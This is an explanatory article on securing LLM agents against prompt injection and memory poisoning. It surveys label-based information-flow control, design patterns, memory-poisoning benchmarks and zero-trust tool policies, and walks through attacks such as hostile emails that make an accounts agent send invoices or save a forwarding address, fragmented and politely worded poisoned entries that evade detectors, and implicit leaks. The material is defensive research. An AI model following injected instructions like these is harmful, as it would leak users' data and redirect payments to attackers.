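The label checks stopped every attack, even with an ordinary agent. Hiding text without checking labels stopped most attacks, but the model could still open a hidden email and follow instructions in it. With the checks on, hiding text let FIDES complete an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

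That comparison makes FIDES look better than it should, because the checks had already severely limited the agent it beats. Average task completion across the four workplaces was 84% for the ordinary agent without any defence and 50% with FIDES. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing its variable names, and newer models would probably do better. Much of the rest was deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

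Hiding text from the model can make it act on incomplete information. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model couldn't see the description of a large payment, so it judged the payment suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password. The action broke no rule and the benchmark counted it as a success, but a person would have read the description first.

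### RTBAS judges which text matters

Hiding text by default is one way to stop one untrusted email from tainting a whole session. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which parts of the context the next step needs and removes the rest before the model produces that step. The step then takes only the labels of the text that remains. If those labels break the policy, the user has to confirm the action.

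Zhong and colleagues built two screeners to make that judgement. One is a second language model, and the other uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of input affects the output. The scores separated relevant from irrelevant text imperfectly. In traces from an agent built on Claude, 44% of the scores for text that a tool call depended on fell in the low range typical of unrelated text.

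In AgentDojo tests, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and lost less than 2% of utility. RTBAS can ask a user to approve a call that FIDES would block in its test, so its utility figure, which looks far better than FIDES's, may not measure the same thing. The screener is also less predictable than a fixed rule. Since RTBAS deletes text it considers irrelevant, a mistake should usually deprive the agent of information instead of letting an attack through. But a screening model has to read the hostile email to judge its relevance, which gives the attacker some influence over what stays in the context.

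### Simpler designs that do less

Many agents don't need flexible planning, and developers can make them safer by removing it. All the designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. CaMeL is an example of the paper's code-then-execute pattern. Four of the other patterns are simpler than the dual-LLM pattern.

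| Pattern | How the accounts agent could use it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "resend last invoice", and never sees the result | Mislead it through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only yes or no | Get their own email misclassified |
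| Context minimisation | The software turns the clerk's request into a database query, then removes the request from the context | Influence the query itself |

Map-reduce suits the clerk's question about which of the morning's emails dispute an invoice. A separate model call reads each email and returns yes or no, and ordinary code lists the emails with a yes. The bookkeeping notice can get onto the list, as could a plain email about a dispute, but it can't affect the answers for other emails or cause anything to be sent.

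Of these patterns, only context minimisation addresses a hidden instruction in a letter that the clerk pastes into the request. It removes the request after the agent has used it to produce the query, so the instruction can't affect the agent's reply.

However, each pattern handles only the work its developer planned for. An agent limited to answering yes or no about a dispute can't negotiate a new payment date. That limit may be an advantage for a company with a few repetitive tasks, since a fixed list of actions is much easier to test than CaMeL's interpreter and policies.

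### Wrong labels at the source

Every label-based design depends on someone deciding what to trust. Narisetty and colleagues consider this decision poorly specified in all the systems they surveyed, and expect it to be where real deployments fail. The tests above do little to measure this problem, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, which made their labels correct by construction.

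In real use, labels are more likely to be wrong or missing. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. If a developer doesn't label an email tool, for example, the checks give no protection and the developer sees no error message.

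Even careful labels can be too coarse. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's server for connecting agents so that it labels content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. If an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private project, the customer's text is then labeled as trusted. The invoice database has a similar problem, because staff write the customer's address but the customer may write the delivery note. A single label for the whole record would either trust the customer's note or block actions that need the address.

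Labels also have to be stored with the data. If an agent copies a new contact address from an email into the customer database, and the database doesn't record where the address came from, the agent will treat it as trusted in the next session. Attack B exploits the same weakness in an agent's long-term memory.

The best reply to this objection is to treat data as untrusted by default, so that a forgotten label causes a blocked action instead of a theft. Microsoft is asking developers whether they would accept this. It also suggests deriving labels from descriptions that tools already publish, such as marking anything from a tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted and anything that requires a login as private. Both measures would produce more false alarms, but developers would notice and could fix them. Neither measure helps with the pasted letter, because it arrives through a channel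 the agent has to trust to be useful.

### Tasks that must act on a stranger's words

Applied strictly, Biba's principle would stop the accounts agent from acting on a customer's request for a duplicate invoice or a change of billing address. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them developers can secure.

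It isn't clear how common such tasks are. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent hasn't yet read. That comes to about 20 of the 97 tasks overall. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six that need the agent to revise its plan.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem called AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each task includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a message on a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first.

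CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main results. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that isn't evidence of security, because the agent accomplished nothing. An undefended agent with GPT-4o completed 53%. DRIFT, which also plans in advance but has a second component that can approve changes to the plan, completed 30% and cut attack success from 38% to under 1%. Completion also fell with other kinds of defence, to 10% with the PIGuard classifier and 7% with Progent's privilege rules. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES.

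The zero probably overstates CaMeL's weakness. Li and colleagues designed every task to defeat a fixed plan. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL normally handles a doubtful value by asking. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. It also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and one might expect a planner that writes its program in advance to finish some of those. Still, handling a customer's inbox is more like AgentDyn's tasks than like work specified in full beforehand.

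Designers have two main replies, and the first is the restricted answer in FIDES. A quarantined model could decide whether an email is a request for a duplicate invoice, and the planning model could then send the duplicate to the address in the database. The email triggers the action but controls none of its details, so the worst an attacker can do is make the company send a customer an invoice they already have. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because most of its tasks didn't need it, so they did not measure there how much it helps with the difficult tasks. The restricted answer also can't help a customer who has a new address, because the address has to come from the email.

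The other reply is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user may have to approve each one. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent carries out all ten.

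Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based designs, because researchers measured FIDES and CaMeL on tasks completed without human approval, then compared them with undefended agents that nobody would run without approvals. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals each. With k = 0, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

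This correction is fair because a clerk who has to approve every email gains little from an agent. But relying on the count means assuming that people approve the right things. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a reason to doubt that, and Kolluri and colleagues measured the count with no attacks under way. Endorsement also makes each decision matter more, because a clerk who endorses a long email after reading the first paragraph has trusted all of it, including any sentences an attacker hid.

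### Leaks that no label follows

Labels follow data as it moves from one value to another, but information can also leak through what the agent decides to do. Suppose a clerk tells the agent that if Patel's account is overdue, it should ask the courier to hold Patel's parcel. The account is overdue, so the agent writes only "please hold this parcel". None of those words came from a confidential record, so the message passes the label check, but the courier can still work out that Patel hasn't paid.

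Computer scientists have called this an implicit flow since the 1970s. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES doesn't prevent it, and that their model doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets. To block every implicit flow, the software would have to stop the agent from doing anything an outsider could observe once the agent had read anything confidential, so an accounts agent could never send an invoice.

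CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One used an indirect dependency between values. In the other, the attacker caused an error in the program, so an observer could learn something from whether it stopped.

For most companies this is a smaller problem than wrong labels. Each leak of this kind usually reveals a single fact, so an attacker would need a great many to get the whole customer list. But someone who needs only one fact, such as whether a company has missed a payment, might find the attack worthwhile.

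### False text that triggers no action

Label checks happen before tool calls, so they, like MELON, miss attacks that work only through the agent's reply. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. CaMeL is explicitly not meant to prevent attacks of this kind.

If the designer requires the text of a message to be trusted as well as its recipient, the agent can't send anyone a summary of an outside email, which is one of the main reasons to have an agent.

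A false summary can also lead to a harmful action by misleading the clerk. Suppose a hostile email gets the quarantined model to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the clerk types the new account number into a payment request. The software labels the number as trusted because it came from the user, and the payment passes every check. An interface that marked the summary as coming from an unknown sender would at least warn the clerk. Microsoft wants its approval dialogs to show where untrusted data came from, but a clerk who types a number into a new request may never see one.

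### Which products use these designs?

Microsoft has gone furthest in putting information-flow control into software that people can use, with an experimental feature in its Agent Framework that developers have to switch on. Once on, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default. If a developer turns hiding off, one untrusted item restricts the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes it.

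GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, also has experimental label checks that users can turn on in a setting. They are meant to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier, in which a stranger posted a request in a public project and an agent replied with data from a private one. With the checks on, an agent that has read both untrusted and private content can't post publicly without review. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption. Microsoft says the checks don't yet cover every tool, and that GitHub's server is the only one they cover so far.

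Google based the model that reviews the Chrome agent's actions partly on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. But the agent's main planning model still reads web pages, which both designs forbid.

Chrome also restricts the flow of data between websites. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) explains that the browser gives the agent one set of sites it may read and another where it may also type and click, and that data can pass only to sites in the second set. This is information-flow control with a label for each website instead of each value. It could stop a hostile shopping page from sending a user's data to an unrelated site. It wouldn't stop attack A in a webmail page, where the attacker's email and the button that sends the copy belong to the same site.

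## How can an agent's long-term memory be protected?

Labels can't protect the next session if the software drops them when it saves text to memory. Attack B depends on this, because nothing in the saved preference shows that a stranger wrote it. Defenders can intervene when the agent writes a memory entry, while the entry is in storage, or when the software retrieves it.

### How text gets into memory and back out

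During or after each session, the software saves to a separate store any information the agent may need later. In a later session, it selects some of these entries, often by their similarity to the new request, and adds them to the context.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of an agent's long-term memory into facts (including users' preferences), records of past tasks, and procedures. Poisoned procedures can do the most damage, because the agent follows their steps directly. Entries reach the memory through four write channels.

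| Write channel | What starts the write | Example in the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | A clerk asks it to remember that she wants totals in euros |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a general rule in the system prompt, such as "save useful facts" | It notes that a supplier closes in August |
| Summarisation | The context fills up or the session ends | It saves a summary of the morning's emails |
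| Task turned into a skill | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | It saves the steps for sending month-end reminders |

An attacker needs a command only for the first channel. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so the attacker only has to supply text that seems worth keeping. Repeating a claim can be enough to get it into a summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

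The email in attack B could use either of the first two channels. It could tell the agent to remember the forwarding address, or it could mention, as if it were common knowledge, that the accounts team sends copies of its invoices to that address.

### Why one agent was easier to poison than another

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, the agent carries out a task that involves reading hostile text. A judging model then searches the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If the instruction is there, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's response follows the instruction.

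The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an open-source agent that writes and revises its own skills. Both used GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Malicious content got into memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced later behaviour in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

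Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES is more permissive about what it saves, and it summarises at a threshold of only 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues didn't vary these settings one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

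HERMES can also make a poisoned skill worse over time. It may revise the skill after each use, and it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. A hostile step that works will therefore survive the revisions, and later steps may depend on it. Attackers got a hostile step into a skill in 58% of attempts. OpenClaw does not create skills this way.

These rates apply to one model and a partly artificial set-up. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers pasted the hostile text next to the user's request and told the agent the text was untrusted external data. A real mail tool would often give no such warning, so the rates for those tasks could be higher in real use.

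### Visible commands and ordinary-looking facts

Some MPBench attacks contain a visible command, such as "remember" or "from now on". Others only state something false that looks like a company policy, a user's preference or a record of past work. OpenClaw saved the false policies and preferences in 8% of cases, while HERMES saved them in 64.5%.

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on the attacks. PromptArmor, this time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did best. It caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with visible signs but only 43% of the ordinary-looking ones. PIGuard caught 38% of attacks. CommandSans caught 52% and DataFilter caught 23%, but both wrongly flagged about half of the harmless texts.

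Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised the share it caught only from 38% to 48%, and its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. PromptArmor got slightly worse with an adapted prompt.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found an even larger gap in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They wrote each attack in a commanding version and a polite, descriptive one. PromptArmor, here running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the commanding versions and 6% of the polite ones. In one of their 16 scenarios, an attacker's email says a colleague has a new address, and the agent later uses that address when the user asks it to write to the colleague. Without a defence, five memory designs running on four models saved the hostile content about 98% of the time, and about 60% of attacks later changed the agent's behaviour.

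A better detector would probably still miss many of the politely worded attacks, because the only thing wrong with an email announcing a new address is that it's false.

### Five memory systems under the same attack

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed its memory. In their opening example, which is almost identical to attack B, an email presents forwarding outgoing invoices as the user's preference. They joined tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences, or trajectories. Each task ran in a new session, and only the memory and the state of the simulated workplace carried over. They inserted one hostile passage into a tool result, normally in the first session, and tracked it through the later ones.

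The table shows results for the 93 trajectories that stay within one kind of workplace, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The last two columns give the share of trajectories in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once after the first session.

| Memory system | What it gives the agent | Later sessions that retrieved hostile text | Later attack, plain wording | Later attack, optimised wording |
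|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, and notes linked to them | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Extracted facts, with the original sessions they came from | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always loaded, plus search results | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 33% | 25% | 30% |

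(The retrieval column is for the plain wording.)

Four of the systems stored at least part of the hostile passage almost every time. Mem0 stored it in only 61% of trajectories, probably because a model first extracts facts from the session and leaves out the rest. Graphiti kept the text of whole sessions but returned only short facts, so much of what it stored never reached the agent. In one banking task, the store contained the complete hostile passage but the search results left it out.

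A second model optimised the wording by repeatedly rewriting the passage, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice tasks. For Letta, this raised retrieval only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 24% to 64%. Letta's low score against the plain wording was therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined attacker.

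The ranking also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini and the same optimised passages, the attacker achieved their goal in 85% of Memora trajectories but 14% of Letta ones. A-MEM and Memora were among the more vulnerable systems on all four models tested, and Graphiti had the lowest share of affected sessions on each.

A memory that already holds plenty of harmless material is harder to poison. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 earlier conversations and ran trajectories that moved between workplaces. Letta never carried out the attack in a later session, but Memora did in 45% of trajectories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in an agent for medical records. With GPT-4o-mini, having six harmless entries already in memory cut the attack's success rate from 62% to about 7%. The rate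 rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three. The tests covered only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a newly installed agent is probably easier to poison than one that staff have used for a year.

Hostile text also spread in all five systems in MemoryDojo. When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, the software saves a record of that session, which may repeat the instruction. With the optimised wording, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these later copies.

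### Entries that are harmless on their own

Checking each new memory entry works only if a harmful entry looks harmful when the agent writes it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,227 cases on ten models. Some cases use a single, plainly harmful entry, while others divide the attack among several plausible entries. For example, an agent might record from one email that the company keeps an archive of outgoing invoices, from another that staff copy every invoice to the archive, and from a third the archive's address. No single entry contains a harmful instruction, but an agent that retrieves all three together may send copies of invoices to that address.

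In the remaining cases, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. In Attack B, for example, the saved preference does nothing until a clerk asks the agent to send an invoice.

The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted, and how often it responded correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Combination of entries | Dormant entry | Correct without an attack |
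|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Ranking entries by how reliable their source is | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Filtering out unusually novel entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94.0% |
| Checking consistency before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Having a model judge each entry before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Source ranking, novelty filter and consistency check together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

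The consistency check stops nearly all the single entries but lets through more than a fifth of the other attacks. Ranking by source works well against attacks that combine fragments, perhaps because they can fail if even one fragment is missing. It barely affects dormant entries, which work alone. When an attacker's fragments got past the write-time defences and the agent retrieved them all together, they caused the harmful response in 84% of cases.

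None of these defences reduced correct responses by more than a percentage point. The test is hard enough to reveal larger losses, since a standard filter that rejects improbable-looking text cut correct responses to 61%. Even with that filter, 59% of attacks still worked.

### Limiting what the agent may save

The simplest defence is to save less. Dash and colleagues recommend a precise policy on what the agent may store, instead of a vague instruction to keep anything useful. They base this on OpenClaw's better results and did not test a narrower policy on the same agent.

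A policy in the system prompt still depends on the model following it. For the accounts agent, ordinary software could enforce a stricter version by accepting only a short list of settings, such as language, date format and sort order, each with a fixed set of values. Attack B would fail because the memory would have no field for a forwarding address. The clerks would lose some convenience because the agent couldn't remember, for example, that a customer likes invoices on the first of the month.

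Dash and colleagues also suggest isolating content by source, though they didn't test this either. The company could keep what clerks type in one store and notes from emails in another, and let the agent use the email notes only to answer questions. This would work only if the software, rather than the model, chose the store, because a model that has obeyed a hostile email might save the email's instruction among the clerk's preferences.

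If the agent needs to save free text, something has to check each entry. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that does this at three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for future usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). Ordinary code then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

risk = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, preferences 0.5 and contact details 0.1. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2.

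If the judging model recognises attack B as an instruction, its risk is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the code rejects it. If the model takes it for a preference, the risk is only 0.4, and the agent can save it. A false change of address scores 0.08. If the message appeared to come from a client, whose origin score is 0.5, even an outright instruction would pass the risk test. Consistent with these gaps in the formula, the middle level still let in at least 70% of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

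The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model looks for signs that an injection has compromised the first. Three of the models admitted an average of 15% of polite attacks at this level, but the small Llama 3.1 8B admitted 77%. Screening entries again at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama.

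The defence did little harm to the agent's answers. In the results for A-Mem (the A-MEM system above), neither the screen nor the strictest level lowered the score for how closely answers matched the reference by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging because the simulated work week used in the test included legitimate changes to meetings and contact details, which a checker could easily have rejected. But the researchers wrote the test themselves, chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and used attackers who knew nothing about the defence.

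Trust scores worked less well for Sunil and colleagues, whose defence combined a model's assessment with checks on the code and the answer. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 entries that reached it, leaving the agent with an empty memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were attacks. Both models are old, but newer ones could fail in the same way, because a model's confidence in an entry isn't evidence that the entry is true.

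### Remembering who wrote each entry

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. It lets the software ask who supplied an entry instead of whether the entry looks suspicious, but the record has to survive everything that happens to the text afterwards. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls the loss of this record laundering and describes three ways it can happen:

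- The agent summarises a hostile email in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker wrote, so the text appears to come from the tool.
- Several hostile entries make the same claim, which then seems well supported.

Louck's design, TMA-NM, labels each memory entry when the agent writes it, based on the channel the content arrived through and regardless of the content itself. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. Before the agent makes a payment, sends an email or takes another action with consequences, ordinary software checks whether an untrusted entry supplied an important value, such as the recipient. If so, the action needs support from at least two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval.

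The definition behind this is short. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to entry x, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent to trusted, and let τ be any series of laundering steps. The design requires, for every x and τ,

D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x)

Laundering cannot raise an entry's authority. Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small version of the design with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none in which untrusted content caused an action without the required support. Part of the argument that this holds for memories of any size was done by hand.

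Louck then compared five approaches on eight models. The first two columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded. The last column shows how often the software carried out a legitimate action based on what an untrusted source said, without checking with anyone.

| Approach | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
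| Recording what each entry derives from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. The last column shows the drawback of TMA-NM, which requires the user to confirm legitimate actions without that support. When Louck no longer let trusted sources vouch for a value, attacks still failed, but the agent completed 77% of tasks instead of 96%.

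The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Louck wrote the benchmark and built the versions of the rival defences that were tested. The fourth row represents designs like CaMeL and FIDES but doesn't test either one, and a developer could extend such designs by storing their labels with each memory entry. TMA-NM's zeros also follow almost directly from its rule, because the benchmark labels every source correctly.

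Two further tests provide better evidence. Louck ran the design on Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it, and the agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. The labels survived the rewriting because the defence keeps them in its own record outside Mem0. Louck also reproduced four attacks from other researchers. The one most similar to attack B makes an agent send data to an attacker's address. It succeeded in 78% of attempts without a defence, in 44% with a model judging the content, and in none with TMA-NM.

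In practice, the defense depends heavily on its labels, which give full authority to anything that enters through the user's turn, including a pasted letter or the text behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Louck also doesn't try to stop a poisoned entry from biasing the agent's answers, and such bias was the main purpose of those buttons.

### Expiry and rollback

An agent could also trust its memory entries less as they age. Sunil and colleagues built this into their defence, but their results don't show whether it works. In one run the memory was empty, and in the other every poisoned entry had a perfect score, so the filter would have removed none of them.

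In Louck's tests, an undefended agent still carried out 51% to 61% of attacks after up to eight unrelated sessions, so waiting alone doesn't make an attack fail. To stop attack B, preferences would have to expire within three weeks, and the clerks would have to repeat their real ones just as often. Expiry suits temporary facts, such as a supplier's August closure, better than lasting preferences.

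Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state. None of these six studies tested it as a defence. If the company discovers attack B three weeks after the email arrived, and knows the arrival date, it can restore the copy from the day before the email arrived, but it will lose everything staff have taught the agent since then.

Deleting only the poisoned preference would keep the rest of the memory, but the spread that Yang and colleagues observed makes this unreliable. Each time the agent sent a copy to the attacker, it may have saved a record of doing so, and the agent could treat those records as established practice in a later session. If every entry lists its sources, an administrator can find and delete everything derived from the email. This makes provenance worth storing even if the agent never uses it to block an action.

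### When should the clerk approve a saved preference?

Suppose the accounts agent keeps free-text preferences and labels each one with its source. The bookkeeping notice arrives through the mail tool, so the forwarding preference stays untrusted even if the agent rewords it. When a clerk next sends an invoice, the software finds that the extra recipient came from an untrusted entry and that no trusted source supports the address, so it asks the clerk to confirm it.

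The clerk might say yes. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command, and an extra copy of an invoice looks much less alarming. The clerk would have a better chance of spotting the problem if the message showed that the address came from an outsider's email three weeks ago, instead of showing only the address.

The software could instead require the clerk's approval when the agent tries to save the preference. The clerk would see one request instead of one for every invoice, and would know that nobody had asked the agent to remember anything. But a mistaken approval would authorise every later copy. Louck ties each approval to a single action with a particular recipient, so a careless approval exposes only one invoice.

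## How does a zero-trust design decide which actions to allow?

Louck's rule that an approval covers one action and one recipient is close to the central idea of zero trust, which is to authenticate and authorise each request separately. A request does not gain access just because of where it comes from or because the system allowed an earlier one.

Zero trust is older than LLM agents. Companies used to rely on a firewall around their network and trusted most of what was inside it, so an attacker who got in could move freely from machine to machine. John Kindervag, then at the research company Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for the alternative. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out its principles in *Zero Trust Architecture*, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They compare the older approach to an airport, where everyone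 who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which makes the trusted area very small.

An agent that logs in once and then calls tools all day is checked only at login, but it can become dangerous later if it reads an email containing malicious instructions.

### NIST's seven principles, applied to an agent

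| NIST principle | For the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Every data source and service is a resource | The inbox, the database, Python, the mail tool and the memory each need their own rules |
| Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | A call from inside the company's network gets no credit for that |
| Grant access per session, with the least privilege | Decide on each tool call, and allow only what the present task needs |
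| Decide by a policy that takes account of circumstances | The answer can depend on the clerk, the task, the time and what the agent has read |
| Monitor the state of all equipment | Check that nobody has altered the agent's tools, skills or settings |
| Enforce authentication and authorisation before every access, and keep re-evaluating | A thousand harmless calls earn the agent nothing on the next one |
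| Collect information and use it to improve security | Log refusals as well as approvals, and correct the policy |

Per-session access is too broad for an agent. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but under their principle on sessions, a system may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". The accounts agent might send a legitimate invoice, read the bookkeeping notice and then send an invoice to the attacker, all within a minute and in the same session. The system can treat the two emails differently only if it makes a separate decision on each call.

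A zero-trust design assumes that an attacker may control any component, including the model, but it still has to trust the policy engine (the software that decides which actions to allow) and its rules. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the rules can make mistakes or unapproved changes, so the company should log and audit every edit. The engine is also a single point of failure, because the agent can do nothing while the engine is offline.

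Rose and colleagues published their guidance two years before Willison coined "prompt injection", but they anticipated the problem. They warn that an attacker might trick software that administers security systems into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They also point out that a company can't impose its internal policies on the general public. Anyone may therefore still email the accounts department, but zero trust limits what the agent can do after reading the email.

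### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to send invoice 1182 to the customer, Patel. The model produces a call to the mail tool, and the system handles it in five steps:

1. **Interception.** The call goes to an enforcement point, which has the only route to the mail tool. The agent can't send mail any other way.
2. **Policy lookup.** The policy engine finds the rules for this tool, this agent and this clerk. (It needs a reliable way to identify both.)
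3. **Check of arguments.** The engine looks up who invoice 1182 belongs to and that customer's address, and compares them with the call. It doesn't rely on anything the agent claims about either.
4. **Decision.** The engine allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The enforcement point carries out the decision and, after a refusal, tells the agent the reason so that it can continue with the rest of its work.
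5. **Log.** The system records the call, the rule it applied, the decision and the clerk.

The next call starts again at step 1, even if it is identical. None of the steps needs a language model.

### A policy for the accounts agent

A default-deny policy lists what the agent may do and refuses everything else. A short one for the accounts agent could look like this:

```
default: refuse

allow mail.read      if mailbox = "accounts"
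allow invoices.read  if invoice.customer is assigned to this clerk
allow python.run     if network = off
allow memory.save    if setting in [language, date_format, sort_order]
allow mail.send      if the only attachment is one invoice
                     and invoice.customer is assigned to this clerk
                     and recipients = [address on file for invoice.customer]
```

In attack A, the notice leads the agent to call `mail.send` with invoice 1182 and the attacker's address. The address on file for invoice 1182 is Patel's, so the last condition fails. No other rule covers the call, so the engine refuses it by default. If the agent instead adds the attacker as a hidden extra recipient, the recipient list has two addresses and the engine refuses that too. The attacker can't have the agent change Patel's address beforehand, because no rule allows changes to customer records. The short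 list of permitted memory settings stops attack B.

Suppose a different email claims that the company has changed banks and asks the agent to tell customers. The agent sends invoice 1182 to Patel with a message that gives the attacker's bank account as the company's new one. The recipient and attachment are correct, so the policy allows the call, and Patel pays the attacker.

The policy permits this because it doesn't restrict the body of the message. If the company required a fixed template for the covering message, this attack would fail, but the agent could no longer answer a customer's question in the same email. An attacker can use any argument that a policy leaves unrestricted for convenience. Rose and colleagues similarly note that a stolen password still gives an attacker whatever access the account is allowed.

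### Progent has a model write the policy

The policy above suits a department that does the same few things every day. A general assistant gets a different task each time, so nobody can write rules for all of them in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and ordinary software to enforce it.

Progent's rules resemble those above. Each names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Progent checks forbidding rules before allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation and tells the agent to try something else. A company can also write permanent rules, which Progent applies first so that a policy for a single task can't allow something the company has forbidden.

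The policy-writing model initially receives only the user's request and the list of tools. If a clerk asks which of the morning's emails dispute an invoice, the model might allow the agent only to read today's mail and look up invoices. It writes this policy before the agent opens any email, so a hostile email can't influence the policy.

Exact rules often depend on information the agent doesn't have yet, so Progent may update the policy after a tool returns a result. A model first decides, without seeing the result, whether an update could be necessary. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. If the result contains a hostile email, the email can influence the model at this step.

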